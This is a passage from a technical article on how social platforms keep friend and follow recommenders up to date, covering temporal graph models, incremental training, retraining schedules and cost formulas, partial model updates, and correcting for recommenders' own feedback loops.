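Snapchat's engineers started with the friendship graph but found that social circles change and that recent contact better predicted new friendships. They replaced it with an engagement graph, which joins two friends only if they have interacted within a recent time window. Three business metrics improved by 8.9%, 5.8% and 10.8%, and the smaller graph took less computation to process.

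Fei and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from deleting old follows on YouTube and Flickr. An age cut-off would delete a ten-year-old friendship, but Snapchat's rule keeps it if the two people were in touch last week. On a follow graph, likes and replies could show that an old tie is still active.

Building the graph only from recent interactions leaves less active users with few or no neighbours. Snapchat's engineers recommend falling back on weaker ties for them. They also found that training the model to predict friendships formed over the following days, while still looking up neighbours in the engagement graph, improved two metrics by about 2% each.

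LinkedIn uses a mix of time spans to choose notifications. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph built from 35 days of activity and a model trained on the 14 days after that. Ties between members and the people whose posts they engage with cover a longer period, so the graph keeps slow-changing relationships. For each member, the model also reads the most recent notifications in order, with their times. The full system raised the click-through rate by 0.62% and weekly active users by 0.10%. LinkedIn rebuilds the graph and members' embeddings once a day, so a click doesn't affect a member's embedding until the next build.

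Some data need updating more than once a day. For its main feed, LinkedIn keeps an index of more than a billion posts in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). It computes each post's text embedding once, while a separate stream keeps updating measures such as popularity. New data reach the index within a minute, and a daily job deletes posts that have passed an age limit. Gupta and colleagues at LinkedIn give the one-minute figure for posts, but they don't report how soon a new follow changes the features that link a viewer to an author.

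### A memory for each account

Temporal graph networks, or TGNs, update a stored summary of each user after every event. Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, developed them at Twitter. Each node has a memory, a list of numbers that starts at zero for a new account. When Maya follows the footballer, the network goes through these steps:

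1. **Message.** The network joins Maya's memory, the footballer's memory, the time since Maya's last event and any details of the new one. It builds a similar message for the footballer.
2. **Aggregation.** If Maya was involved in several events at about the same time, the network keeps only the latest message or averages them.
3. **Memory update.** A small neural network combines the message with Maya's old memory and decides how much of each to keep.
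4. **Embedding.** When the platform needs a prediction, the network combines Maya's memory with those of her neighbours, using attention to decide how much each neighbour counts.

In a simplified update, each account's new memory is 80% of its old one plus 20% of the other account's old one. Maya's memory moves immediately from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.64, 0.36), and the footballer's from (0.0, 1.0) to (0.16, 0.84), with no retraining.

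The embedding step lets an inactive user's embedding change. If Maya doesn't use the platform for three months, nothing updates her memory. Suppose the accounts she follows have meanwhile turned to the World Cup and their memories average (0.2, 0.8). Weighting her memory and theirs equally gives the embedding (0.42, 0.58), which reflects their new interest.

The researchers tested how well different models predicted future interactions on Twitter. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when real interactions rank above false ones.

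| Model | Memory | Uses neighbours | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | No | Yes | 65.8% | 60.1% |
| TGAT | No | Yes, with times | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| JODIE | Yes | No | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| TGN | Yes | Yes, with times | 94.5% | 91.4% |

Memory made the largest difference, and adding neighbours improved the results further. GraphSAGE came much closer to the TGN on Wikipedia data, scoring 93.6% against 98.5%, so the gap depends heavily on the data.

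A TGN can still be slightly out of date, because it processes events in batches for speed and all predictions in a batch use the same memory. With the batch size of 200 that Rossi and colleagues chose, the last prediction in a batch doesn't use the 199 events before it. The learned weights also stay fixed after training, so the network keeps updating its memories with an old rule.

VK decided against using a constantly updated memory for friend suggestions. Utushkin and colleagues expect it to need more computation per request, whereas looking up stored embeddings added no measurable delay.

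### Simple counts that rival complex models

Qarkaxhija and Scholtes (2026), in *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?*, built a model with only 9 to 13 learned parameters and no embeddings. It keeps counts of past events, and each event's weight decays exponentially with age. Some counts measure how popular each account is, and others track which accounts people tend to follow next after a given account.

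Suppose four people followed the goalkeeper and three of them followed the same striker next. The raw estimate for the striker is 75%, which is unreliable with so few cases. The model therefore adds one imaginary case in which the chance of following the striker equals the striker's overall popularity, say 1%. The estimate becomes (3 + 0.01) / (4 + 1), or about 60%. If nobody had followed anyone after the goalkeeper, the estimate would be 1%. The learned parameters set the weight of each kind of evidence. During the test these weights stay fixed, while the counts update after every event.

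The model had the best score on 7 of 16 datasets, including both follow graphs. Scores are mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Count model | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (follows) | 65.3 | 59.6 |
| Flickr (follows) | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 59.6 | 70.7 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 53.2 | 72.7 |

The fading random walk that Fei and colleagues tested scored 10 to 11 points higher still on the two follow graphs, although the papers may have used different set-ups. Neither method learns anything about individual users that could go stale between training runs.

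Recent follows were the most useful part of a user's history. On all 16 datasets, the model gave the most weight to the last account when predicting the next. On the seven datasets that limit repeated links, including both follow graphs, looking back 20 accounts instead of 5 added at most 0.41 points. Updating the counts after every 200 events instead of after each one reduced the number of datasets on which the model led from 7 to 4. The researchers took the neural models' scores from other publications, where updates may have been less frequent, so some of the simple model's advantage could come from fresher data.

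Many neural models ignore an edge's age, so they may also be missing an easy signal. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* suggests adding a parameter that controls how much recent events count.

These results don't justify abandoning neural models. In the follow-graph tests, a model picks the right account from a list with 100 random alternatives, which is much easier than ordering a few hundred plausible suggestions. On Snapchat, GNN embeddings improved a system that already used friend-of-friend search. Average scores also don't show whether a simple rule and a neural model succeed on the same cases. *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?* (2026) addresses this by comparing the two on matched queries.

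### Updating the weights without starting over

When the relation between the graph and future follows changes, the model's weights have to change too. *GraphSAIL* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prediction error of a model in a large app store, measured by normalised log loss, was 1.53% higher after five days without an update. Incremental training updates the existing model by training it only on new data.

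Training only on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting. If the newest data come from the week of a World Cup final, the model may shift so far towards football that it loses what it had learned about Maya's interest in cooking.

GraphSAIL reduces forgetting through knowledge distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one:

loss = loss on new data + a × self + b × local + c × global

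The numbers a, b and c set the strength of each penalty.

- The self term measures how far each embedding has moved. It counts more for users whose past activity is large compared with their new activity.
- The local term measures the change in the dot product between a user and the average of their earlier neighbours.
- The global term groups users and items into clusters and measures how much each node's similarity to those clusters has changed.

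Suppose Maya and the average of her cooking accounts both start at (0.8, 0.2), so their dot product is 0.68. If training moves only Maya, to (0.5, 0.5), the dot product falls to 0.50 and the local penalty is (0.68 − 0.50)² = 0.032. If training moves Maya and the cooking accounts together to (0.2, 0.8), the dot product is still 0.68 and the local penalty is zero, though the self term would still penalise the move.

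Xu and colleagues tested GraphSAIL with two GNNs on records of places people visited (Gowalla) and of music artists they tagged (LastFM). Compared with training on new data alone, GraphSAIL raised recall in the top 20 by 7% to 10% on LastFM and by 1% to 4% on Gowalla. Full retraining still had clearly higher recall on Gowalla. With the simpler GNN, it reached 0.131 against 0.110 for GraphSAIL, but took 62 minutes instead of 27 seconds.

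In the app store, GraphSAIL had 5.8% lower error than a model trained from scratch on 14 days of data, and it took 3.5% of the training time. Simple incremental training alone cut the error by 3.5%, so most of the gain came from concentrating on the latest data. These tests involve apps, places and music. Follows last longer, so a model of a follow graph might gain less from concentrating on the latest day and lose more by forgetting.

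#### Bringing back what the new data leave out

Training on new data can also leave parts of a model unchanged. If nobody interacts with Carla's account this week, her embedding stays the same, but the weights that use it change. When she becomes active again, her old embedding may no longer work well with the new weights. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, found this pattern in advertising data, where their incremental model's AUC was lower on records containing features that had been absent for longer.

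FeSAIL counts the periods, s, since each feature last appeared, and resets s to zero when the feature returns. It then adds a fixed number of old records to the new training data, chosen to cover as many missing features as possible. By default, a missing feature has a weight of 1/s + 1, so features that disappeared recently take priority because they are more likely to return.

Suppose Carla has been absent for one period, Elif for two and Dev for four, which gives them weights of 2, 1.5 and 1.25. One old record contains Carla and Elif, a second contains Carla and Dev, and a third contains only Elif. FeSAIL first picks the record with Carla and Elif, which has a total weight of 3.5. It then counts only features it hasn't covered yet, so it picks the second record, which adds 1.25, over the third, which adds nothing. Choosing records one at a time in this way always achieves at least 63%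 of the best possible total weight.

The method also limits how far the embeddings of long-absent features can move, because the model could easily overfit to a few old records. On four advertising and media datasets, FeSAIL's AUC was 0.003 to 0.010 higher than that of the best earlier method, and 0.019 to 0.026 higher than that of a model updated only with new data. The paper reports an average AUC improvement of 1.21% over the best earlier method, but that figure averages the gains in AUC and log loss.

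On a social platform, an account could disappear from the new data because the recommender stopped showing it. Replaying old records of the account would keep its embedding compatible with the current weights. But those records reflect how users responded at the time, so if they have since lost interest, replay would teach the model an outdated preference.

### Recommending from a user's own history

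Sequence models do without the follow graph. They represent a user as a list of recent actions, much as a language model represents a sentence as a list of words. When Maya follows a football account, that follow joins her list immediately, so the model can use it without a graph snapshot.

LinkedIn uses a fine-tuned language model to find posts for its feed. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how the system turns records of posts and members' activity into text prompts, from which the model computes embeddings. The system processes updates in small batches, which keeps the embeddings only a few minutes old. Smaller batches would make them fresher but require more computing power.

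Choosing posts using language-model embeddings, without data on the relationship between viewer and author, works well for posts by strangers, where the topic matters most. Gupta and colleagues, some of whom worked on both LinkedIn systems, report that engagement fell significantly in live tests when they chose posts from a member's own network this way. LinkedIn now gives the model for those posts both embeddings and relationship data, including a summary of the member's history from a sequence model.

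CRAFT, the best sequence model in Qarkaxhija and Scholtes's comparison, matches each candidate against the user's recent interactions. It beat the count model on Taobao and Yelp but not on either follow graph. A person's own history may be enough to predict their next purchase, while predicting their next follow also depends on what similar people follow. A sequence model also has little data on someone who has just joined, and its weights become outdated as any model's do.

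### Fresh data from the same loop

None of these designs by itself separates follows that users would have made anyway from follows prompted by recommendations. A GNN averages both kinds, a TGN updates its memory after both, and a sequence model treats both as signs of interest. Chen and colleagues note that the feedback loop can strengthen biases over time. A model that updates faster also learns sooner from the effects of its own recommendations.

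Favouring recent edges can make the problem worse. On Bluesky, the share of follows that came from starter packs was about twice as high among new follows in December 2024 as in the whole graph, so a model trained only on that month's edges would have learned far more from packs. People compile those packs, but the same would happen on a platform whose recommender had recently begun to produce more follows.

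| Design | What goes in | What it computes | What it refreshes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive encoder | Features and current neighbours | An embedding, using fixed weights | Neighbours and embeddings | Users with few follows or weak features |
| Edge decay | Follows and their ages | A weighted average or count | The influence of old neighbours | One recent follow can dominate, and inactivity has no effect |
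| Sliding window | Recent interactions | Embeddings from a smaller graph | Neighbours | Quiet users and long-standing interests |
| Temporal graph network | Each new event | A memory for each node, then an embedding | Neighbours and embeddings | Higher cost per request, and an ageing update rule |
| Fading counts | Each new event | Popularity and follow-on rates | Counts, in place of embeddings | Datasets where neural models find richer patterns |
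| Distillation (GraphSAIL) | New data and the old model | New weights close to the old ones | Weights and embeddings | Less accurate than full retraining in some tests |
| Replay (FeSAIL) | New data and selected old records | New weights and rarely seen embeddings | Weights and embeddings | Old records may reflect outdated preferences |
| Sequence model | A user's recent actions | An embedding or score without the follow graph | The user's history | New users, and posts from a user's own network |

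## When to retrain, and on how much data

Most of the designs in the previous section still need retraining at some point, which is expensive. A platform pays for computing time and for the engineers who check and launch each model, and it risks launching a bad one. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a recommender that trains on 2 trillion tokens of user behaviour in every refresh cycle. That is about as much data as a large language model trains on, but the engineers have to repeat the run regularly.

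Engineers can retrain at fixed intervals, after a set number of new events, or when a statistical test (a drift detector) finds that the data has changed. They can also train continuously on incoming data and publish new weights every few minutes or hours.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose each day of age costs the platform a further a per day, in lost engagement or revenue. A model that is t days old then costs a × t per day. If the platform retrains every T days, these losses add up to aT²/2 over one interval. Adding the cost of one retraining, c, and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

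cost(T) = aT/2 + c/T

The cost is lowest where its slope, a/2 − c/T², is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/a)

With a = 100 and c = 800, the best interval is √16 = 4 days.

| Interval | Loss from age, per day | Retraining, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| 2 days | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 days | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 8 days | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 14 days | 700 | 57 | 757 |

Retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of a and c are good enough. The best interval grows with the square root of the training cost, so a model four times as expensive to train needs retraining half as often.

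The formula assumes that a new model is up to date when it launches. VK's friend recommender takes about 2.9 days to train and to compute everyone's embeddings, so its weights are already that old at launch. A delay of d days adds a × d to the daily cost, or about 290 in the example. The best interval stays the same, but shortening the delay might save more than any change to the schedule.

### If the loss levels off, or retraining changes the graph

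The loss may level off, as Zhu and colleagues' idea of bounded drift suggests. If it levels off at 300 a day in the example, never retraining costs 300 a day, less than the 400 a day of the best schedule. If it levels off at 600, retraining every four days is still best. In general, regular retraining is worthwhile only if the loss would otherwise rise above √(2ac), the daily cost of the best schedule. On a social platform the loss may not level off, because new users keep joining.

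Retraining can also change which accounts users follow. A new model suggests accounts that the old one didn't, and the resulting burst of follows may make the new model less accurate soon after launch. If each burst costs 1,000 in total, the effect is the same as raising c from 800 to 1,800, which lengthens the best interval to six days.

The opposite can happen after a platform launches its first recommender. In the earlier follow-rate example, the prediction error started at 2 percentage points and halved with every retraining, whatever the model's age. If each point of error costs 100 a day, the first retraining saves 100 a day, the second 50 and the third 25. Over 30 days, that adds up to 3,000, 1,500 and 750, so if each retraining costs 800, only the first two pay for themselves in that time. This platform should retrain quickly after the launch and less often later.

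The feedback loop makes it hard to measure how stale a model has become. Engineers usually estimate this by testing an old model on recent data, but newer models helped produce that data, so the estimate may include drift that would not have happened if the platform had kept the old model. The studies below don't separate this drift from drift that would have happened anyway, and none of them tests a recommender on a follow graph.

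### How fast models have aged in practice

In *Temporal Dynamics in Online Recommender Systems*, Verachtert (2023) reports experiments with Olivier Jeunen and Bart Goethals that compared the accuracy of frozen and up-to-date models over time, using data from two news sites and a cosmetics shop. On both news sites, the frozen models became less accurate within a few hours, much faster on Adressa than on Globo. In the shop, a week-old item-kNN model was still 95% as accurate as a new one.

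The old shop model was nearly as accurate as the new one, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.7. On a follow graph, such a difference in rankings could lead users to follow different accounts, even if the two models were equally accurate.

The researchers then varied how often they retrained. On the news sites, two updates an hour were significantly better than one every four hours, but a third update per hour brought no significant further improvement. In the cosmetics shop, updating more than once a day brought almost no gain. The cost of an update varied even more than its benefit. Hourly retraining on the Adressa data for a month would cost about $0.47 for item-kNN. A matrix factorisation model, which takes two hours to train, would cost $1,180 a month even if each run started only after the last had finished.

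In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stale weights alone by freezing an advertising system's click-prediction model while still updating users' histories and stored embeddings. The model's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, the 0.81% advantage in the main comparison would disappear in about 16 days, but they tested gaps of only up to four days, which is too short to show whether the decline stays linear.

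In a much longer test, *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier of Stack Exchange questions for 52 weeks. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing, and showed no sign of levelling off. Retraining every quarter kept the AUC much more stable, with a jump after each update.

### Retraining when the data have changed

A news site that retrains every hour wastes updates at night, when few people read and editors publish little. Verachtert, Jeunen and Goethals tested three ways to place the same number of updates at better times:

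- **Count events.** The platform retrains after a set number of new events. If it expects 120,000 events a day and can afford 24 updates, it retrains after every 5,000.
- **Count unexpected events more.** Each event adds 1 divided by the score that the model gave it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A click that the model scored 0.5 adds 2, and one that it scored 0.1 adds 10. The platform retrains when the total passes a threshold.
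- **Watch a cheaper model.** The platform keeps updating a simple list of recently popular items, and retrains the main model when the list has changed enough.

The table gives NDCG@10, in percent, for EASE, an item-based model that is more accurate than item-kNN but slower to train. The news tests lasted two days with 24 updates, and the shop tests lasted 14 days with seven updates.

| Dataset | Fixed interval | Events | Unexpected events | Cheaper model | Fixed interval, twice the updates |
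|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 4.61 | 4.69 | 4.73 | 4.65 | 4.86 |
| Globo (news) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Private news site | 4.61 | 4.77 | 4.73 | 4.55 | 4.94 |
| Cosmetics shop | 8.09 | 8.03 | 8.10 | 8.12 | 8.24 |
| Private shop | 14.79 | 14.78 | 14.79 | 14.71 | 14.86 |

On all three news datasets, timing updates by counting unexpected events raised the score by about 2.6%. That is between a third and a half of the gain from doubling the number of updates, without any extra training. On the shop datasets, timing made less than 1% difference. The researchers also report a 12% gain in recall for the cosmetics shop, but this is hard to believe because doubling the updates there raised recall by only 2%.

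These comparisons make the new schedules look slightly better than they are, because the researchers adjusted each threshold until it produced exactly the planned number of updates in the test period. A live platform can't do this in advance.

They also ran five live tests:

| Site | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News | Every 15 minutes against every 30 | 2% more clicks |
| Traditional shop | Every 3 hours against once a day | No significant difference |
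| Flash-sale shop | 8 updates a day against 4 | 20% more clicks, 25% more purchases |
| News | 48 well-timed updates a day against 96 at fixed times | No significant difference on two of three lists, under 1% worse on the other |
| Flash-sale shop | 8 well-timed updates a day against 8 at fixed times | 2% more clicks |

The well-timed schedules used the model that needed less compute, because the method based on unexpected events was harder to build into the live system. At the flash-sale shop, better timing produced a tenth of the gain that came from doubling the number of updates. Better timing therefore helps most when a platform can't retrain more often.

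Counting unexpected events might also suit follow graphs because a recommender shows the accounts it scores highest. Follows that result from its suggestions would therefore add little to the total compared with follows it didn't predict. A schedule that counts all events equally would trigger retraining after a burst of follows caused by the recommender.

#### Drift detectors

Drift detectors have a similar weakness, because a change in the recommender can change the data enough to trigger another retraining. They also don't account for the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn et al., 2025) found that detectors worked well when retraining was cheap but triggered it far too often when it was expensive.

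Their own method forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, then weighs the difference against the cost of retraining, taking the uncertainty of the forecasts into account. It beat the existing methods on seven classification datasets. They also proved that over T periods, the best schedule contains at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that training on one more period of data can change the error rate. Suppose wrong predictions would cost 10,000 a day if all of them were wrong, and a model one day newer changes the error rate by at most one percentage point. With a retraining cost of 800, α is 0.08, L is 0.01 and √(α/L) is about 2.8. Over three days the limit is 0.2, so the platform shouldn't retrain at all. Over 30 days it is 27, whereas the interval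 formula suggests seven or eight. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out retraining than for choosing a schedule.

Detectors can save resources if they are reliable. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, studied models that predict hard disk and computing job failures. Retraining only after a detected change used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, but the saving depended heavily on the choice of detector.

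A triggered schedule may also look well timed only because it retrains more often. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) controls for this by comparing its triggered updates with the same number of evenly spaced ones. The triggered updates performed better, although a periodic schedule also did relatively well among the other methods.

### Training without stopping

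Continuous online training removes the wait between runs, but the platform still has to send the new weights to the servers that make recommendations. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta dealt with this for one of its largest models, which takes up terabytes. The paper measures accuracy by normalised entropy, the model's prediction error divided by the error of always predicting the average rate. After seven hours without an update, the model's accuracy was more than 0.6% worse than a fully fresh model's, and Meta's limit for such losses was 0.01%.

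Sending the whole model could take hours. Sending only the parts that had changed would have helped little, because ten minutes of training changed 58% of the model. QuickUpdate therefore sends only the changes most likely to matter:

1. The system trains continuously on new data.
2. At regular intervals, it ranks the rows of the embedding tables, each of which represents one user, video or other item. A row ranks high if its optimizer state, a running measure of how strongly training has adjusted it, has changed a lot since the last update.
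3. It sends the top few percent of rows, along with all the small remaining layers of the model.
4. After several partial updates, it sends the full model, leaving out inactive rows.

The ranking that selects which rows to send has to use recent change. In a test that sent 10% of rows, this criterion recovered all the accuracy that a full update would have gained, while ranking rows by the total size of their optimizer state recovered only 70%. The row of a footballer who has been famous for years may have a high total even if training has barely changed it today, whereas the row of a player who has just become famous is changing quickly.

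When each update included 5% of rows, accuracy stayed within the 0.01% limit for more than six hours before the model needed a full update. Overall, the method sent less than one-thirteenth as much data as full updates.

Later systems have tried to shorten the remaining delay. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, point out that sending just 5% of a 200-terabyte model means sending 10 terabytes, which takes more than 14 minutes over a typical fast network. Choosing which rows to send by the size of their changes can also miss small but important changes, such as emerging trends. Their system, LiveUpdate, avoids most of the transfer by training on the serving machines, whose processors were at most about 20% busy at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

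LiveUpdate stores the changes to a table as the product of two smaller matrices, A and B. For a table of one million rows and 16 columns, this takes about 3 million numbers instead of 16 million if A has three columns. Leaving out rarely updated rows reduces this to less than 2% of the size of the original tables. The system was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than methods that send partial updates. It still copies the full model from the training machines every hour so that errors don't build up.

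Meta has also replaced partial updates in part of Instagram. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin et al., 2026) describes a system that has run on Reels since late 2025, in an early ranking stage that narrows thousands of candidate videos. The system replaced three update paths, one of which sent partial updates of the kind QuickUpdate uses. Training now writes each video's embedding directly into the table that the servers read, so new embeddings arrive in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes. Engagement with new content rose by 5% to 6%.

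Continuous training also has to reconstruct the data the model had when it made each recommendation. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that records the cut-off time of the user's history at each request and later matches the user's response to the history up to that time. VK looks up past versions of its friendship graph for the same purpose.

### Small updates between full retrainings

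Small updates and full retraining can work together. Suppose frequent updates on new data cost only 8 each and fix most of the loss from age, but leave an error that costs a further 4 a day for each day since the last full retraining. If the two losses simply add up, the platform can apply the interval formula to each:

- Small updates: T = √(2 × 8 / 100) = 0.4 days, at an average cost of 40 a day.
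- Full retraining: T = √(2 × 800 / 4) = 20 days, at an average cost of 80 a day.

The total is 120 a day, compared with 400 for full retraining alone. These numbers are made up, but LiveUpdate has a similar structure, with local updates every few minutes, a full copy every hour and complete retraining over days or weeks if the model needs a fundamental change. Small updates save little if they make the model forget older patterns, because the leftover error then grows quickly and full retraining is needed more often.

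The choice of training data also affects the schedule. In a study by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, training on only the most recent data instead of the full history reduced energy use by up to 25%. If this lowered c from 800 to 600, the best interval in the earlier example would shrink from 4 days to about 3.5, and the cost would fall from 400 a day to 346. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on the data, as the earlier tests of training windows showed.

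A model can also learn from recent outcomes while using old data as input. Ploshkin and colleagues update their advertising model every day on the last three days of clicks, but the user histories it takes as input can go back a year. A follow recommender could do the same by training on recent follows and computing embeddings from the whole graph, which would keep the old ties that still help predict new ones.

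Engineers who hold back their newest data to compare models should retrain on that data too before launch. In one test on beauty products, *Time to Split* found that including the held-back period in retraining raised the score from 0.022 to 0.040. Part of that gain may come from having more data, not only newer data.

### When old and new embeddings meet

Refreshing only some embeddings can do more harm than refreshing none. Suppose a new training run swaps the cooking and football coordinates. Maya's embedding changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), although her tastes haven't changed. If the platform updates her embedding but not the accounts', the baker's and the goalkeeper's scores swap, and she gets football suggestions. *Search-Based Serving Architecture of Embeddings-Based Recommendations* (2019) describes this risk in systems that store items' embeddings in a search index but compute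 users' embeddings separately.

The safest solution is to switch the model and all its embeddings at once. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes a shopping platform that keeps using its old model and embeddings until it has computed a complete new set, which keeps the versions consistent but delays the new model. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) describes the same trade-off for an index that groups items by their embeddings. Updating the index piece by piece during training is faster, but recomputing everything guarantees that the embeddings and the index agree.

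Mixing old and new embedding rows did no harm in QuickUpdate and even brought small gains. This is probably because all the rows came from one continuous training run, which adjusts each embedding a little at a time. An hour-old row is slightly out of date, but its coordinates still mean nearly the same thing as a new row's.

Old embeddings can make predictions worse even within one run. Before the change on Reels, prediction error was higher in live use than in training, by 12.1% for predictions of which content users would choose and by 5.2% for reshares. Na and colleagues attribute this gap partly to embeddings from a version of the model that could be hours old. Missing embeddings and differences between training and serving data also contributed. The new system cut the gaps to 1.6% and 3.4%.

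Other teams may also depend on the old embeddings. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) notes that it can take years for every team to move to a new version. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes LinkedIn's solution, a matrix trained to convert new embeddings into approximations of the old ones. In Maya's case, the matrix would swap the two coordinates back, turning (0.2, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.2). LinkedIn found no loss of quality in its tests, so teams could put off retraining their existing models.

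Engineers can also train a model to work with old embeddings. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model at the Russian technology company Yandex that combines a stored summary of each user's history with their latest actions. Production summaries lag by about two days, so during training the researchers removed the last two days of events from the history behind each summary. This taught the model how much weight to give a summary of that age. The summaries stay useful long enough that the system recomputes them only when a user clicks an ad, plus once a week for less active users. A friend recommender that stores its embeddings for a day could likewise train on friend lists from a day before each suggestion.

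## Separating users' preferences from the recommender's own influence

A model retrained every hour still learns from follows that earlier recommendations prompted. Suppose a platform shows a baker to half of its users and a potter to one user in twenty. The baker gains far more followers, so the next model ranks bakers higher, even if users like both equally.

Engineers who want to correct for this influence may be trying to estimate either how users would respond if the platform showed them every account equally often or what they would do if it recommended nothing. The two can differ greatly. For example, perhaps 4% of users who see the potter would follow her, but only 0.1% would ever find her on their own.

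### Recording where each follow came from

The simplest remedy is to record the source of each follow, such as a suggestion, a recommended post, a search or a profile visit. Engineers can then exclude follows prompted by the recommender from the training data or give them less weight. For example, Maya chose her three cooking accounts herself but followed the football account after a suggestion, so only the football follow would be excluded or given less weight.

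| Treatment of the football follow | Maya's embedding | Goalkeeper's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.42 |
| A quarter of the weight | (0.74, 0.26) | 0.31 |
| Dropped | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.26 |

If Maya really has become a football fan, dropping the follow discards the best evidence of it. Dropping every edge that came from a recommendation could also remove much of the graph, since suggestions once produced more than half of LinkedIn's connections.

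The labels can be wrong too. Someone may ignore a suggestion and search for the account the next day, so the platform has to choose an attribution window, the period after a suggestion in which a follow counts as a response to it. A short window misses late responses, and a long one includes follows that would have happened anyway. The record of which suggestions people saw may also be unreliable. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy of about 30% at Spotify between the recommendations that servers sent and those that the app displayed.

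This method misses mediated edges because the log shows Ana's follow of Carla as an ordinary one. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* could remove such edges because its simulation tracked who introduced whom. A platform could track some of these introductions by recording whose repost led to each follow, but it would miss the connection if Ana saw the repost and searched for Carla a week later.

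### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Inverse propensity scoring keeps all the follows and corrects for how often the platform showed each account. It divides each follow by the probability that the platform would show that account to that user.

| | Baker | Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | 50% | 5% |
| Users who see the account | 500 | 50 |
| Follows | 20 | 2 |
| Weight of each follow | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 |
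| Weighted follows | 40 | 40 |
| Typical error | ±9 | ±28 |

The baker has ten times as many followers, but the weighted totals are equal. If everyone saw both accounts, each would gain about 40 followers.

These are averages, and the potter's estimate is very noisy. About one time in seven, nobody follows her and the estimate is 0. About as often, four or more people do, and the estimate is at least 80. The typical error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly

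1 / √(N × p × r)

where N is the number of users, p the chance of exposure and r the follow rate among users who see the account. This gives 22% for the baker and 71% for the potter, whose estimate would need ten times as many users to be as precise as his.

Dividing follows by views would have given the same answer here, but it is misleading when the recommender chooses who sees an account. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users love pottery. The platform shows the potter to half of them and to 5% of everyone else. Among those who see her, 20% of the fans and 2% of the others follow. She gains about 11 followers from 95 views, a rate of 11.5%. Weighting each follow by the inverse of the user's chance of seeing her gives 10 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 follows per 1,000 users, or 3.8%, which is the rate if everyone saw her.

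During training, a single follow with a weight of 20 can change the model a lot. Engineers therefore often cap the weights or self-normalise, dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights. Both methods reduce noise but introduce some bias. For example, a cap of 10 would cut the potter's expected total from 40 to 20.

*Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno, 2025) applied capped, self-normalised weights to recommending people to one another. One of its datasets came from Epinions, a review site where users listed the reviewers they trusted. Two users counted as a match if each trusted the other. The method raised the ranking score (NDCG@10) from 0.468 to 0.472, and the share of users who appeared in at least one person's top ten from 43% to 45%. A simpler form of exposure weighting had an NDCG@10 of 0.465, slightly worse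 than no correction.

The data don't record which users Epinions showed to each person, so the researchers estimated exposure from signs of popularity. But some people are popular because others like them, and correcting for exposure this way would wrongly penalise them.

Correcting for exposure with bad estimates can be worse than not correcting at all. On simulated data, the method scored 0.307, compared with 0.299 without correction. When Kawamura and colleagues removed important inputs from their exposure model, the score fell to 0.295. A "doubly robust" version did better, at 0.302. It adds a second model that predicts how each pair would respond, and with enough data it gives the right answer if either model is correct.

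### Using the previous model's own probabilities

A platform doesn't have to estimate these probabilities if it stores them when it makes each recommendation. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, base their method on the fact that past data can affect the next recommendations only through the model trained on them. Correcting for that model's choices is therefore enough to break the loop:

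1. The current model assigns each account a probability of appearing to each user, and the platform stores it.
2. The platform makes its recommendations and records the responses.
3. Engineers weight each response by the inverse of its stored probability and retrain on the data from all rounds.

A people recommender usually stops suggesting an account once the user follows it. The probability of recommending that account is then zero, so its weight, 1/0, is undefined. The method therefore uses the user's earlier response for the later rounds.

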